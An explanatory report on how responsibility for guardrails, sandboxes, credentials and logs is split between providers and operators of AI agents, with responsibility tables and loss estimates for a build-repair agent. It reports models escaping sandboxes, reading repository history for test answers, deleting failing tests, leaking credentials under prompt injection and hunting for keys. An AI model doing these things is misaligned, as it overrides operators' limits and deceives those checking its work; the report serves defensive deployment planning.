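# Managed and self-hosted AI agents: who is responsible for guardrails, sandboxing and harm

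## What managed and self-hosted agents are

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by choosing and using tools over many steps. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent asked to fix a broken program can read the error messages, open the files, change them, run the tests and try again. This work runs on somebody's computers, and two components, the harness and the sandbox, determine whether the agent is managed or self-hosted. The harness is the program that calls the model, passes its requests to tools and returns the results. The sandbox is an enforced boundary that limits which files, processes and network connections are available to the code the agent runs.

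An agent is managed if a provider (the company that supplies the model, the agent service or both) runs the harness and the sandbox. It is self-hosted if the operator (the person or organisation that deploys the agent and sets its access) runs them, even if the agent uses a provider's model through an API, the interface through which one program calls another. Whoever runs a part is usually the one who can restrict, monitor and repair it, and providers publish how they divide these duties with their customers.

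Suppose a software firm of 40 people wants an agent to repair its builds, the automatic runs that turn source code into a working program and test it. When a build fails, the agent reads the build log and any related issue (a bug report on the project's tracker), edits the repository that holds the code, runs shell commands to test the change, and deploys the result to a staging system, which is a test copy of the live service. Anyone on the internet can file an issue, and the build logs also contain text from outsiders. The job is realistic. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, sells an agent service called Claude Managed Agents, and Anthropic's *Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter* (2026) lists fixing broken builds first among the critical work that agents are taking on.

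### One request, from instruction to action

Suppose a build fails overnight, and in the morning a developer tells an agent to find the cause, fix it and put the fix on staging. The harness adds standing instructions and a list of the available tools, then sends everything to the model as text, and the model returns text. Octopus Deploy, which sells deployment software, likens the model in such a system to a string function that takes a prompt and returns a response. The model cannot open a file or a web page on its own. It can only request an action, such as printing the build log, and the harness either carries out the request or passes it to the place where the tool runs. The result goes back to the model, which then makes its next request. This loop is most of the principle behind agents. Oxide (2026), a maker of cloud computers, describes them as systems that perform inference (running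 the model) and execute tool calls in a loop.

To fix the broken build, the agent might read the log and find a test that started failing after a library update, then find a user's issue describing the same error. It edits two files, runs the tests in the shell, sees one more failure, edits again, sends the change to the repository and calls the deployment tool. Each step is a separate pass through the loop, from model to harness to tool and back.

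Besides passing messages, the harness organizes the agent's work. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of how developers build such systems, describes an agent that must add a feature to a large repository, run the tests and submit the change for review. With only a prompt, the model has to keep track of the repository's structure, the project's conventions and the state of the work at once. A harness makes the same model's task easier by sequencing the steps, validating the outputs and managing failures. OpenAI's guidance, which Octopus Deploy quotes, also puts approvals and tracing in the harness. So whoever runs the harness controls most of the points where someone could add a check.

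Commands run in the sandbox, typically a container or a virtual machine. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the connection between the harness and the sandbox as a single function that takes a tool's name and an input from the harness and returns a string. The harness works the same way whatever kind of machine is at the other end, so a provider can run one part while a customer runs the other.

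Sending code to the repository and deploying to staging both require credentials, the passwords and tokens that prove who is asking. Anthropic first built its service with everything, including credentials, in one container. It explains that an attacker could get the credentials just by making the model read its own environment. The company then moved them out of the sandbox's reach. The service now uses a repository's token at the start of a session to copy the code and set up the connection, so the agent can send changes without handling the token. For tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside services, a vault outside the sandbox stores the tokens and a credential proxy attaches them to requests.

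The last part is the log. In Anthropic's service, the harness can add to the log but not rewrite it. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* lists its contents as every model call, tool call and result. If a harness crashes, a new one reads the log and resumes from the last entry. The log is also the main evidence for anyone who later has to find out what an agent did, so it matters a good deal whose database holds it.

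### Four arrangements

Agents are commonly set up in one of four ways, which differ in who runs the model, the harness and the sandbox. The 40-person firm will try the three marked with letters.

| Arrangement | Model | Harness | Sandbox | A current product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully managed (A) | Provider | Provider | Provider | Claude Managed Agents with Anthropic's cloud sandboxes |
| Split hosting (B) | Provider | Provider | Operator | Claude Managed Agents with self-hosted sandboxes |
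| Self-hosted harness, provider's model (C) | Provider | Operator | Operator | Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents |
| Self-hosted with an open-weight model | Operator | Operator | Operator | OpenClaw with Lemonade Server |

The product names are misleading. "Self-hosted sandboxes" are a form of split hosting, and "self-hosted Claude Managed Agents" are not managed agents as this report uses the term.

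In the fully managed arrangement, the operator writes a configuration and the provider handles the rest. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* describes a service, still in beta, in which the operator chooses the model, instructions and tools, and Anthropic supplies the harness and a cloud sandbox where the agent can run shell commands, edit files and search the web. The operator still decides what the agent may access, so a token with excessive permissions gives the agent the same excessive access on Anthropic's computers as it would on the operator's own. Two companies can also share the provider's role. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership* (2026) announced a preview of the same service for Amazon Bedrock, in which Amazon's cloud arm, AWS, runs the service and Anthropic supplies the harness.

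Split hosting leaves the harness with the provider and moves the sandbox to the operator. Anthropic added this option in May 2026. In the setup described in Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes*, the operator runs a small program, the worker, on its own machine. The worker checks Anthropic's queue for work, claims a session, runs each tool call locally and posts the result back. It needs only outgoing connections, so the operator does not have to open its network to incoming ones. In Red Hat's demonstration of the same flow, each session gets a fresh sandbox, which the worker tears down when the session ends.

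Anthropic's launch post, *New in Claude Managed Agents*, says that files and repositories do not leave the customer's perimeter. This is true of the repository as a whole but misleading about its contents. When the agent opens a file, the file's text becomes a tool output, and Anthropic's documentation says that tool inputs and outputs still go to Anthropic, because the model could not continue without them. The post also offers customers sandboxes from Cloudflare, Daytona, Modal or Vercel. An operator who uses one of these involves another company and runs little of the sandbox itself.

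In the third arrangement, which Anthropic opened as a private beta in November 2026, the customer runs the whole service: a server, its database and the workers. KIberblick's *Claude Managed Agents jetzt im eigenen Netz* (2026), a German trade article, says the customer must now secure these machines, install updates and spot unusual use, which Anthropic did before, and it considers the effort high for small teams. It also repeats the documentation's warning that the agent's shell is a real shell with all the rights of the worker, so only the container or virtual machine around it provides isolation.

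Local coding agents also belong in this third group, and they are the form that a firm of 40 is far more likely to encounter. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are harnesses that a developer can install on a laptop and that connect to a model over the network. The vendor updates the harness, but it runs on the developer's machine, where Claude Code has access to the user's files, shell and network, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. Larger companies can run these sessions on shared machines instead of laptops. Anthropic's *Run Claude Code sessions on your own compute* describes a setup in which a company's platform team operates the machines for all its developers and each session has a separate copy of the code.

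OpenClaw is harder to place. It is an open-source agent that runs continuously on the user's own machine and takes instructions through chat apps. Its central program, the Gateway, is the harness, and maintainers, including volunteers, publish and patch the software in place of a vendor. OpenClaw's *Security* describes cautious defaults: the Gateway on an ordinary machine accepts connections only from that machine, and most chat channels reply to strangers with a pairing code. It also covers a profile with full access and no sandbox. The user chooses the model in the settings. OpenClaw's *Common recipes* shows how to connect the Gateway to Ollama, a program for running open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download), on the same computer, on another computer in the local network, or in Ollama's own cloud. Changing a few lines of configuration can therefore move OpenClaw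 from the fourth arrangement to the third.

### Where the model stays

People who self-host an agent to keep their data on their own network often keep less of it there than they expect. Help Net Security's *Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents keeps agent credentials in your environment* (2026) notes that Claude runs outside the customer's network even in the fully self-hosted version. According to KIberblick, every model call therefore sends the conversation so far, including tool inputs and outputs, to the model provider. For the build-repair agent, that includes source code, log lines and any secrets that have leaked into the logs.

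The provider keeps some control along with the data. KIberblick reports that when a safety filter at Anthropic blocks a request from a self-hosted agent, a different and possibly weaker Claude model answers unless the operator has switched this off. The provider's filter can therefore change how the agent works even if the operator runs every server in the chain.

Running the model at home removes that dependence. AMD's *Running OpenClaw Locally with Lemonade Server*, last validated in August 2026, pairs OpenClaw with an open-source program that runs models on the user's hardware. NVIDIA promises that in a similar set-up no data leaves the machine unless the user adds cloud or other outside services. Both companies sell the hardware, and OpenClaw's own advice has been more cautious. OpenClaw's *Local Models*, a page from early 2026, recommended at least two top-specification Mac Studios or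 an equivalent machine, at about $30,000 or more, and warned that small or heavily compressed models raise the risk from malicious text. Prices and models have changed since, but the cost and the risk explain why so many self-hosted agents still call a provider.

A service Amazon announced in December 2026 blurs the line between managed and self-hosted models. Amazon now offers Claude inside customers' own data centres, so prompts stay in the building. AWS installs and operates the equipment, while the customer supplies space and power. This report classifies models by who runs them, regardless of location, so this model is not self-hosted because a provider still runs it.

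### The build-repair agent in three deployments

In deployment A, the firm uses a fully managed service. The provider runs the model, the harness and the sandbox. The firm supplies a configuration and stores the credentials for its repository and staging system in the provider's vault.

In deployment B the provider keeps the harness, and a worker on a server inside the firm's network runs the commands. The firm also has to get the code onto the worker, because a session with a self-hosted sandbox doesn't accept a repository as an attachment, according to Anthropic's documentation. Under the same documentation, customers should keep their Claude API key off the worker's machine, since the agent's tool calls could read it, along with any other key left there.

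In Deployment C, a developer installs a harness on her laptop on her own initiative and connects it to a provider's model. The agent works under her logins, so it has access to the repository, the staging system and everything else she has signed in to. It is sandboxed only if she has switched a sandbox on, and it can run without anyone else at the firm knowing that it exists.

### Limits, and what they are up against

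A guardrail is any rule, check or approval meant to stop an unwanted action. It may be an instruction in the prompt, a second model that screens commands, or a person who clicks "allow". Many guardrails depend on the judgement of a person or a model, which is sometimes wrong. A sandbox restricts what the agent can do, whatever the model or the user is trying to do. It can have flaws too, but it can block a bad action without having to recognise it as bad.

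Anthropic divides the risk of a deployment into how likely a failure is and the blast radius, which is the most damage an agent could do with the access it has. The company says better training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood of failure, while the blast radius grows as agents become more capable and customers grant them more access. Anthropic has an interest in claiming that failures have become less likely, but readers don't need to trust the company to accept that the blast radius is growing, since that follows from what people now let agents do.

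Anthropic sorts the causes of harm into three groups. One is user malice or carelessness. A developer at the 40-person firm, under deadline, might tell the agent to get round a check that annoys him, or approve a destructive command he does not understand. Another is model misbehavior, where the model takes a harmful action that nobody asked for, such as deleting a failing test when told to make the build pass. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task, and search a repository's history for the answers to a coding test. It does not expect the problem to fade as models improve, because although stronger models make fewer plain errors, they are better at finding routes that nobody thought to forbid.

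Outside attackers are the third group. They can attack the harness or the proxy as they would any other software, or they can use prompt injection, which hides instructions in material an agent reads. The agent may follow these instructions as if they came from its user. For the build-repair agent, that material is the issue tracker and the build log. A connector that has passed every malware check can still give the model a README file containing hidden instructions. Anthropic reports that on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses. The second figure is the better one for planning if the issue tracker is public, because outsiders can keep filing issues.

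The groups overlap in practice. In a February 2026 exercise, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into starting Claude Code with a malicious prompt that looked like routine work, and in 24 of 25 runs Claude sent cloud credentials to an outside address. An attacker wrote the instruction, a careless user delivered it, and the model complied. Anthropic concluded that the model's own defences had little basis for detecting the attack, because the request came from the legitimate user, and that only limits on file and network access would have stopped it.

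The three deployments differ in those limits. In all three, an instruction that an outsider hides in an issue reaches the model. In A, the resulting commands run in a container at the provider, which also holds a copy of the repository. In B, they run on a server inside the firm's network. In C, they run under the developer's own user account, on the laptop where she is also signed in to her email.

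## Listing who runs and secures each part

Anyone who deploys or audits an agent can start with a simple table of who is responsible for each control, meaning any guardrail, sandbox setting or record that restrains the agent or shows what it did. Each control gets one row, which lists who can change it, who patches its flaws, who can see it fail and who must be told when it does.

A single "owner" column would hide differences that cause trouble, such as who enforces the egress allowlist, the list of outside addresses a sandbox may contact. Help Net Security reports Anthropic's suggestion that an agent for broken builds might need only two entries, the host of the code repository and the registry that supplies software libraries. The firm chooses the entries in both deployments. Anthropic's systems enforce them in deployment A, but in B the firm's own firewall does, so the firm must also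 patch that firewall. If a bad firewall update lets all traffic through, nobody at Anthropic is in a position to notice.

A firm can find the rows by following one request from the developer's instruction to the staging system and noting each point where somebody could refuse or record something. For the build-repair agent, this gives seven rows: the agent's instructions and tools, the harness, the sandbox, the allowlist, the credentials, the screening of text from outsiders, and the log. The firm can fill some cells from the provider's documents and others from its own decisions. It needs to settle any that are still empty before the agent runs.

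### Where the division of duties comes from

Providers' lists of duties originated in cloud computing. A company with its own servers was responsible for all of their security, from door locks to passwords. When Amazon's cloud arm, AWS, began renting out virtual machines in 2006, it controlled the building, the hardware and the software that splits one computer among many customers, while the customer controlled the operating system and everything installed on it. Neither could secure the whole system alone, so AWS published a division of duties in which it is responsible for security "of" the cloud and the customer for security "in" the cloud. Other large cloud companies published their own versions of this document, which is generally called a shared responsibility model. Whether it is binding in a dispute depends on the contract around it.

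How responsibility is divided between provider and customer depends on the product. A customer who rents a bare virtual machine patches its operating system, while one who rents a finished email service manages only accounts and settings. The customer always decides who gets access, and for an agent that decision matters more than most others.

Agents fit the scheme badly in one respect. On an ordinary rented server, the program does what the customer's developers wrote. An agent's commands come from a model that the provider trained, working from the customer's instructions and perhaps from text that a stranger put in an issue. Neither side wrote the command, so a list with two columns has no obvious place for it, and the providers have dealt with this differently.

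### Anthropic's list for customer-hosted sandboxes

Anthropic's *Security model* is specific to Deployment B. In it, the company takes responsibility for the parts it runs, which it lists as the integrity of sessions and the work queue, isolation between customers, and "agent-context minimization" (presumably, limiting what the agent is given to read). The customer's list is much longer and includes the quality of the sandbox image (the template from which each sandbox starts), outbound network traffic, key storage and replacement, the permissions of the process that runs the tools, and the retention or deletion of any session content that reaches the worker.

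Anthropic also lists four things it cannot do for these customers. It can detect unusual patterns of use, but it cannot know that a customer's key has leaked. It does not inspect the sandbox image, so it will not find out if someone has tampered with a component inside it. It cannot isolate one tool from another within the sandbox, and it cannot enforce data retention on the customer's machines. All four affect who can see a control fail, which in these cases is either the firm or nobody. Few vendors state these limits so plainly, and an auditor could copy the list into the table almost unchanged.

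Anthropic and the customer share responsibility for some controls. Anthropic hosts the memory store, which holds notes that an agent keeps between sessions, even when the customer hosts the sandbox. During a session, the worker keeps a working copy on the customer's machine. If the worker stops before its clean-up step, the customer has to remove that copy. When the customer marks a store read-only, Anthropic blocks changes to the original, but shell commands in the sandbox can still alter the local copy. Later tool calls in the same session usually read the altered copy, and inspecting the original would not reveal the change.

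Logs can also be stored on both sides. Anthropic's *Reference* states that session transcripts persist until the customer deletes them, even with self-hosted sandboxes. The worker may also have kept tool outputs locally. A firm that wants to remove a password that appeared in a build log has to check both the session transcripts and the worker's local storage.

Neither column of Anthropic's list includes defence against prompt injection or customer notification. The customer can limit what a manipulated agent can reach, and Anthropic trains its models to resist manipulation, but neither is listed as responsible for screening what the agent reads. Anthropic says it can detect anomalous use of a key, but doesn't say it will tell the customer.

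In deployment A, the fully managed service, the weak point is configuration. According to *Securing Claude Managed Agents*, a guide by the security vendor Pluto Security, developers set the tools, network mode and credentials separately for each deployment, through the API. Cowork, Anthropic's agent for users' own computers, has organisation-wide settings, but Pluto Security says the managed service has none, so there is no central control to stop a developer from shipping a permissive configuration. Pluto Security recommends reviewing these configurations and keeping their history, as a firm would with code. This should take a software company little extra work, since it already reviews code. Pluto Security also reports that Anthropic decrypts and inspects all outbound traffic from its own sandboxes, so Anthropic can see a suspicious outgoing request in A but not in B.

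### AWS's lists for microVMs and instances

AWS sells a competing service, Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, which can host an agent in two ways. By default, each session gets a microVM, a small virtual machine that AWS runs and then destroys when the session ends. Customers can instead use instances, which are ordinary virtual machines in their own AWS account.

AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* divides responsibility for the microVMs between AWS and the customer, as is traditional for cloud services. AWS is responsible for the infrastructure, the isolation between microVMs, the underlying network, and availability. The customer is responsible for the agent's code and the libraries it depends on, access rules, network configuration, and the security of every command that runs in a session.

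Even a single task, such as patching, can be split between the provider and the customer. AWS always patches the kernel, the core of the operating system. It also patches the language runtime (the software that executes, say, Python programs) if the customer uploads only code. A customer who uploads a container image has to rebuild it with current components. Once a language version passes its end-of-support date, AWS stops patching it but leaves it available, so the customer has to move to a newer version or run with known security holes. AWS also warns that a patch can break code that relied on the old, insecure behaviour. For customers who cannot accept that risk, it suggests container images, which they update themselves.

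AWS explicitly makes the customer responsible for preventing prompt injection. This is clearer than Anthropic's silence, though the customer can only partly prevent it. The customer can filter issues before the agent reads them and restrict what the agent may do afterwards, but cannot retrain the model. AWS offers a gateway that screens requests and applies rules to them. The gateway protects only the traffic that passes through it, so the customer has to block the direct route around it.

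If a customer also uses AWS's harness, AWS maintains the harness code and checks that each request has the right form, according to its *Security and access controls*. AWS does not examine the meaning of prompts or restrict how the agent behaves. Anyone who logs in can use every tool the customer has configured. The harness also loads skills, which are bundles of instructions and scripts, without inspecting them. If the firm lets its build-repair agent load a skill from somebody else's repository, the firm takes responsibility for that repository, including any later changes to it.

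The customer is also responsible for monitoring. One AWS log records who called the agent, another records which command ran, and a request number links the two. AWS advises customers to set alarms on these logs and review them regularly. Otherwise, an incident can be fully logged without anyone looking at the record.

On instances, the customer gets more control but less isolation. AWS's *Security model and permissions for Runtime Instances* warns that agents on the same instance are not isolated from one another, and that any code on the instance can read every agent's credentials. The customer has to put agents that should not trust each other in separate sessions, each of which has its own instance. The customer can also run an agent in a privileged mode that gives it full control of the machine. Such an agent can stop the AWS components that collect its logs, and AWS says the record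 might then be incomplete. AWS can still shut down the instance from outside.

The cells for privileged mode and patching in the instance version of the table need some explanation. Switching on privileged mode takes the same permission as editing any other setting of the agent, so anyone who can edit the agent can also remove this limit. AWS logs each such change, but someone at the customer has to read the log. AWS's security guidance for instances does not specify who updates their operating system, so an auditor should ask before assuming that the answer for microVMs also applies.

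The customer does not have complete ownership of these machines either. AWS creates and configures them through a role that the customer approves and can restrict, but deletes them through a separate role that the customer's organisation-wide policies do not restrict.

### OpenAI's guidance

OpenAI's *Sandbox security* covers agents that work in an environment the customer supplies. It tells customers to use isolated machines, allow traffic only to approved addresses and keep other companies' credentials outside the environment. The advice resembles Anthropic's, but OpenAI does not list what it secures itself.

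Who secures a connection depends partly on where it starts. A program called the executor runs in the customer's environment and carries out the agent's commands. Tools that use MCP, the connection standard described earlier, can connect from that environment or from OpenAI's service. The customer's firewall can stop the executor from contacting an unapproved server, but connections that start at OpenAI don't pass through it. A single "network limits" row would therefore be wrong for some tools, and the firm should split it by where the connection starts.

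OpenAI probably secures much of what it has not made the customer responsible for, since it runs those systems. But someone may need the table after an incident, so it should mark a part as unassigned until OpenAI confirms in writing that it secures that part.

### What moved to the customer on 12 November 2026

Lists like these go out of date quickly. In May 2026, when Anthropic introduced customer-hosted sandboxes, The Decoder's *Anthropic adds self-hosted sandboxes and MCP tunnels to Claude Managed Agents* correctly reported that companies could not run the agents entirely on their own premises. On 12 November Anthropic opened a private beta in which the customer runs the whole service except the model. The article also said that the product offered no solution for companies wanting to control the model's execution, and that is still true.

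With split hosting, Anthropic ran the harness, the stored credentials and the session history. In the new version, the customer runs, patches and monitors all three. KIberblick adds that Anthropic has no remote access to the server or its logs. Customers who want the service for its privacy will welcome that, but it also means Anthropic cannot investigate an incident until the customer sends it evidence.

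Customers who host the software themselves also take on several smaller duties. A company that serves groups with different levels of trust needs a separate installation for each group. Vonk (2026) explains in *Self-hosted Managed Agents* that the server never deletes a session because of its age, so old sessions stay until somebody removes them. Self-hosting does not make everything harder, though. The customer must approve code hosts, web tools and MCP servers before an agent can use them, so a forgotten setting tends to block the agent. Customers can also export the log in a standard format to the monitoring tools they already have.

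Anthropic keeps some influence through the model. If the customer calls the model through Anthropic's API, each request carries identifiers for the session, agent and environment, and Vonk found no setting that turns them off. The identifiers contain no names or content. A greater concern for the table is that a substitute model may answer a blocked request. According to Vonk, nothing reports the switch, so people can notice it only by reading the session afterwards.

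Owen (2026), in *What self-hosted Claude Managed Agents means for you*, cites a headline from The New Stack, a technology news site, that gives self-hosting customers eight hours to act on a safety risk flagged in the software. Owen relies on the headline alone and notes that it doesn't specify what counts as acting or what happens if a customer misses the deadline. This is too little evidence to plan around the eight-hour figure. If the contract does contain such a clause, though, it would settle a point that the other documents leave open, and customers would need someone available at all hours to receive the warning.

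Vonk concludes that responsibility moves to the customer, who still depends on the model's supplier. He had not run the beta, and his account and KIberblick's both rest on Anthropic's documentation, so neither is independent evidence of how the software behaves. The documentation is still the right source for how duties are divided. The question has little practical importance for the 40-person firm, since access goes through Anthropic's account teams and the extra work would fall on staff who already have other jobs to do.

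### OpenClaw's trust model

For OpenClaw, the open-source agent, the model supplier is often the only provider in the table. The maintainers publish the software, and the operator runs and secures it. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* sets out what the software is meant to protect. Its central rule is one trust boundary per Gateway, which means that each Gateway serves one person or one team whose members trust each other. Everyone who can message an agent with tools shares the agent's permission to use them. By default, an agent running outside a sandbox can also read and message the sessions of every other agent on the Gateway. People who do not trust each other need separate Gateways, preferably on separate machines or at least under separate user accounts.

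The maintainers also list the kinds of reports they close without action. They close reports of prompt injection unless the report also shows a way past a policy, a login or the sandbox. They also close reports that assume hostile users on a shared Gateway, and complaints that a logged-in operator can read the sessions there. By default, the agent runs commands on its host without asking for approval. This surprises many newcomers, but the maintainers call it a deliberate choice for a single trusted operator.

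The maintainers reason coherently from the assumption that an attacker can manipulate the model, so they learn nothing new about the software from a demonstration that someone has done so. They want operators to control first who may talk to the agent, and then where it may act. In their experience, most failures are ordinary cases in which someone messaged the bot and it did what they asked. A report about strangers sharing a Gateway describes a set-up that the maintainers tell people to avoid.

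OpenClaw's maintainers say that a session identifier only routes a message and does not prove what the sender is allowed to do. AWS likewise does not check that a session identifier belongs to the person using it, and it makes the customer's software responsible for matching users to sessions. The main difference is that AWS runs each session on its own machine by default, while an OpenClaw operator has to build that separation.

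Critics question whether the controls OpenClaw does promise are reliable. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) classifies the security advisories (formal notices of vulnerabilities) filed against the project. The February snapshot had 190 advisories, and the April version has 470.

| Part of the system | February 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
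| Connections to the Gateway | 40 | 121 |
| Incoming chat messages | 35 | 119 |
| Rules on which commands may run | 46 | 77 |
| Passing of tool calls | 40 | 69 |
| Container boundary | 17 | 39 |
| Plugins and skills | 7 | 28 |
| Text the model reads | 5 | 11 |
| Host system, model provider, links between agents | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 190 | 470 |

The researchers argue that OpenClaw makes its trust decisions separately in each layer, so a repair in one layer doesn't fix the others. They also object that the framework never enforced isolation itself, so the sandbox's strength depends on how the operator configured the container software.

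OpenClaw became famous within weeks and attracted many security researchers, so its list of advisories is longer than a lesser-known project with the same flaws would have. An advisory also doesn't prove that anyone was harmed. Nor does the low count for text the model reads show that the risk is low. If the maintainers were already applying their present rule in the spring, most reports of plain prompt injection would never have become advisories.

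Even so, the distribution supports the critics on a point that the maintainers' reasoning does not answer. The maintainers tell operators to rely first on controlling who can reach the agent, but 240 of the 470 advisories, just over half, involve gateway connections and incoming messages, where that control is applied. It is reasonable to say that prompt injection alone is not a bug, on the grounds that other controls will contain it, but that argument depends on how well those controls work.

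Suwansathit and colleagues date the 470 advisories between 31 January and 15 April, or more than six a day. The maintainers can publish fixes at that rate, but an operator still has to install them. Some companies sell hosted versions of OpenClaw, which gives a third party a role in patching. One of them, Cloudways, names the OpenClaw Foundation in its terms as the software's maintainer, separate from the host. A customer should ask such a host how soon it installs fixes after the foundation publishes them.

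### The table for the build-repair agent

The firm can fill in its own table. Deployments A and B use Claude Managed Agents, and C is a harness on one developer's laptop. "Unassigned" marks a duty that neither the documents above nor the firm's arrangements so far clearly assign to anyone. The table has no row for the model because the provider runs and updates it in all three deployments.

Deployment A, fully managed:

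| Control | Who can change it | Who patches it | Who can see it fail | Who must be told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and tools | Any developer who can deploy the agent | Firm | **Unassigned** | Firm |
| Harness | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Firm, but **unassigned** who tells it |
| Sandbox | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Firm, but **unassigned** who tells it |
| Egress allowlist | Firm | Anthropic | Anthropic, and the firm if it reads the log | Firm |
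| Credentials | Firm | Anthropic, for the vault | Firm, at the repository and staging system | Firm |
| Screening of issues and build logs | Firm | **Unassigned** | **Unassigned** | Firm |
| Session log | Firm can delete it | Anthropic | **Unassigned** | Firm |

Most of the gaps in A come from a lack of monitoring. The firm has passed nearly all the patching to Anthropic, but nobody has the job of reading the log or noticing that a colleague has widened the agent's permissions. One named developer could do both in a short weekly check, with a second person reviewing each change to the configuration. To close the notification gap, the firm needs to ask Anthropic whom it would contact after a failure on its side, and to set up an address that more than one person reads.

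In deployment B the rows for instructions, harness and screening stay as they are. The credentials row changes only by one addition, the key with which the worker identifies itself to Anthropic. These rows are different or new:

| Control | Who can change it | Who patches it | Who can see it fail | Who must be told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Firm | Firm | Firm | Firm |
| Egress allowlist | Firm | Firm | Firm, in the firewall's records | Firm |
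| Worker's key | Firm | Firm, by replacing it | Firm, or Anthropic if use looks odd | Firm, but **unassigned** whether Anthropic tells it |
| Local copies of agent memory | Firm, and the agent's own commands | Firm | Firm | Firm |
| Session log | Firm can delete both copies | Anthropic and the firm, each for its own copy | **Unassigned** | Firm |

Most of these cells contain "Firm", which makes responsibilities under B look more clearly assigned than they are. In a company of 40, "Firm" may mean one person who set up the server and is on holiday. Before the agent starts, the firm should replace each "Firm" entry with a named person and a deputy. If it can't find names for the patching column, A is the safer choice, even if the firm would like to keep the repository in the building.

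Deployment C, on the developer's laptop:

| Control | Who can change it | Who patches it | Who can see it fail | Who must be told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and tools | Developer | Developer | **Unassigned** | **Unassigned** |
| Harness | Developer | Vendor or maintainers publish fixes, developer installs them | Developer | **Unassigned** |
| Sandbox, if switched on | Developer | Vendor or maintainers publish fixes, developer installs them | **Unassigned** | **Unassigned** |
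| Egress allowlist, if there is one | Developer | **Unassigned** | **Unassigned** | **Unassigned** |
| Her logins | Developer | Developer, by replacing them | Firm, at the repository and staging system | **Unassigned** |
| Screening of issues and build logs | Developer | **Unassigned** | **Unassigned** | **Unassigned** |
| Local log | Developer, and an agent without a sandbox | Developer | **Unassigned** | **Unassigned** |

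The last column is entirely blank because the firm may not know about the agent. If the agent pushes a harmful change, the repository will record her name, and colleagues will reasonably assume that she made it. The log on her laptop could show who did, but an agent without a sandbox has the same rights as she has and can alter that log. The firm cannot assign duties for an agent it doesn't know about, so it first needs a simple rule that before connecting any agent to the repository or the staging system, a developer tells a named colleague which harness it uses, which logins it has and whether its sandbox is on.

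## Estimating how much damage an agent could do

Once the firm knows which agents it has and who runs each part, it can estimate how much damage each agent could do. The estimate starts with what the agent can access, which can change quickly. Anthropic says it now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, which it would have rejected outright a year earlier.

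### Making the inventory

The firm lists every file, account, credential, network destination, budget and person the agent can reach, including those its task never requires. Beside each entry, it writes the worst thing that could happen through it and what that would cost.

Some of that access is easy to miss. In *OpenClaw (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, Cruz describes a test in which the security firm Bitsight asked its own OpenClaw installation for the key to its model account. The configuration file did not contain the key, but the agent searched the machine and found it. So the inventory has to include every secret stored on the machine, even those nobody meant to give the agent.

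For files, the type of permission matters as well as the location. Anthropic's Cowork can open a folder as read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion, and the worst possible loss differs for each. For network destinations, the firm should list each address and what the agent could do there, such as publish a file. The firm should also list budgets, because an intruder can run up costs without touching any data. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* names cryptocurrency mining as a likely use of hijacked agents.

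An agent can also affect systems it doesn't log in to. If the firm automatically releases whatever is in its repository, an agent that can write to the repository can damage the live product without a production login. The figures below assume that a person reviews every release. The dollar amounts here and in the rest of the section are also assumptions.

| Access | Deployment A | Worst loss in A | Deployment C | Worst loss in C |
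|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | A copy of the repository | $30,000 (theft of source code) | Every file on the laptop | $90,000 (theft of source code and customer documents) |
| Accounts | Repository and staging system | $5,000 (loss of staging data) | The same, plus production and email | $400,000 (loss of production data) |
| Credentials | None inside the sandbox | $0 | Saved passwords and keys | $400,000 (the same data, through a copied password) |
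| Network destinations | Code host and library registry | Already counted under files | The internet and the office network | $20,000 (damage to other machines) |
| Budgets | Model account with a $1,000 cap | $1,000 | Model and cloud accounts with no cap | $15,000 |
| People | Readers of the issue tracker | $2,000 (a misleading public reply) | Everyone she can email | $25,000 (a false payment request) |

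Deployment B starts with the same entries as A, plus whatever the worker's server can reach inside the firm's network. If that server also holds a database backup or an administrator's key, B can be closer to C than to A.

The list goes out of date. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, a 2026 paper, points out that agents like OpenClaw can install new skills from a marketplace or change their own code. Anthropic says that a tool hosted by another company can change its behaviour after a customer has approved it. The firm should therefore repeat the exercise whenever it adds a tool or widens a permission, and every few months in any case.

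### Worst loss and expected yearly loss

The worst loss is the most a single failure could cost. The expected yearly loss is an average, found by multiplying the yearly probability of each failure by its cost and adding up the results:

expected yearly loss = (probability₁ × loss₁) + (probability₂ × loss₂) + …

Suppose the build-repair agent has a 2% chance each year of taking a destructive action, such as wiping a database. If it can reach the $400,000 of production data, the expected loss is 0.02 × $400,000, or $8,000 a year. If it can reach only the $5,000 of staging data, the expected loss is $100 a year. The model, the task and the probability are the same in both cases.

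The 2% is a guess, so the firm should check whether its conclusion depends on it. For any probability from 0.5% to 5%, the expected loss is $2,000 to $20,000 with production access and $25 to $250 without it. These ranges don't overlap, so the firm can decide to remove production access without knowing the probability precisely.

An average of $8,000 a year also hides what the firm would go through. In 49 years out of 50 it would lose nothing, and in the remaining year it would lose $400,000, which could close a company of 40 people. A large company with hundreds of agents can reasonably plan around the average. A small one should first decide what single loss it could survive and remove any access that exceeds it. (The $400,000 assumes that the firm cannot restore the data; working backups would lower it.)

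Guardrails mostly make a destructive action less likely, while restricting access reduces the loss if one happens. A check that stops nine out of ten destructive actions would cut the expected loss from $8,000 to $800, but the worst loss would still be $400,000. To get the expected loss down to $100 with checks alone, the firm would need a probability of 0.025% a year, or one destructive action in 4,000 years. The firm has no practical way to test for a rate that low, but it can find out in a few minutes whether the agent has a production login.

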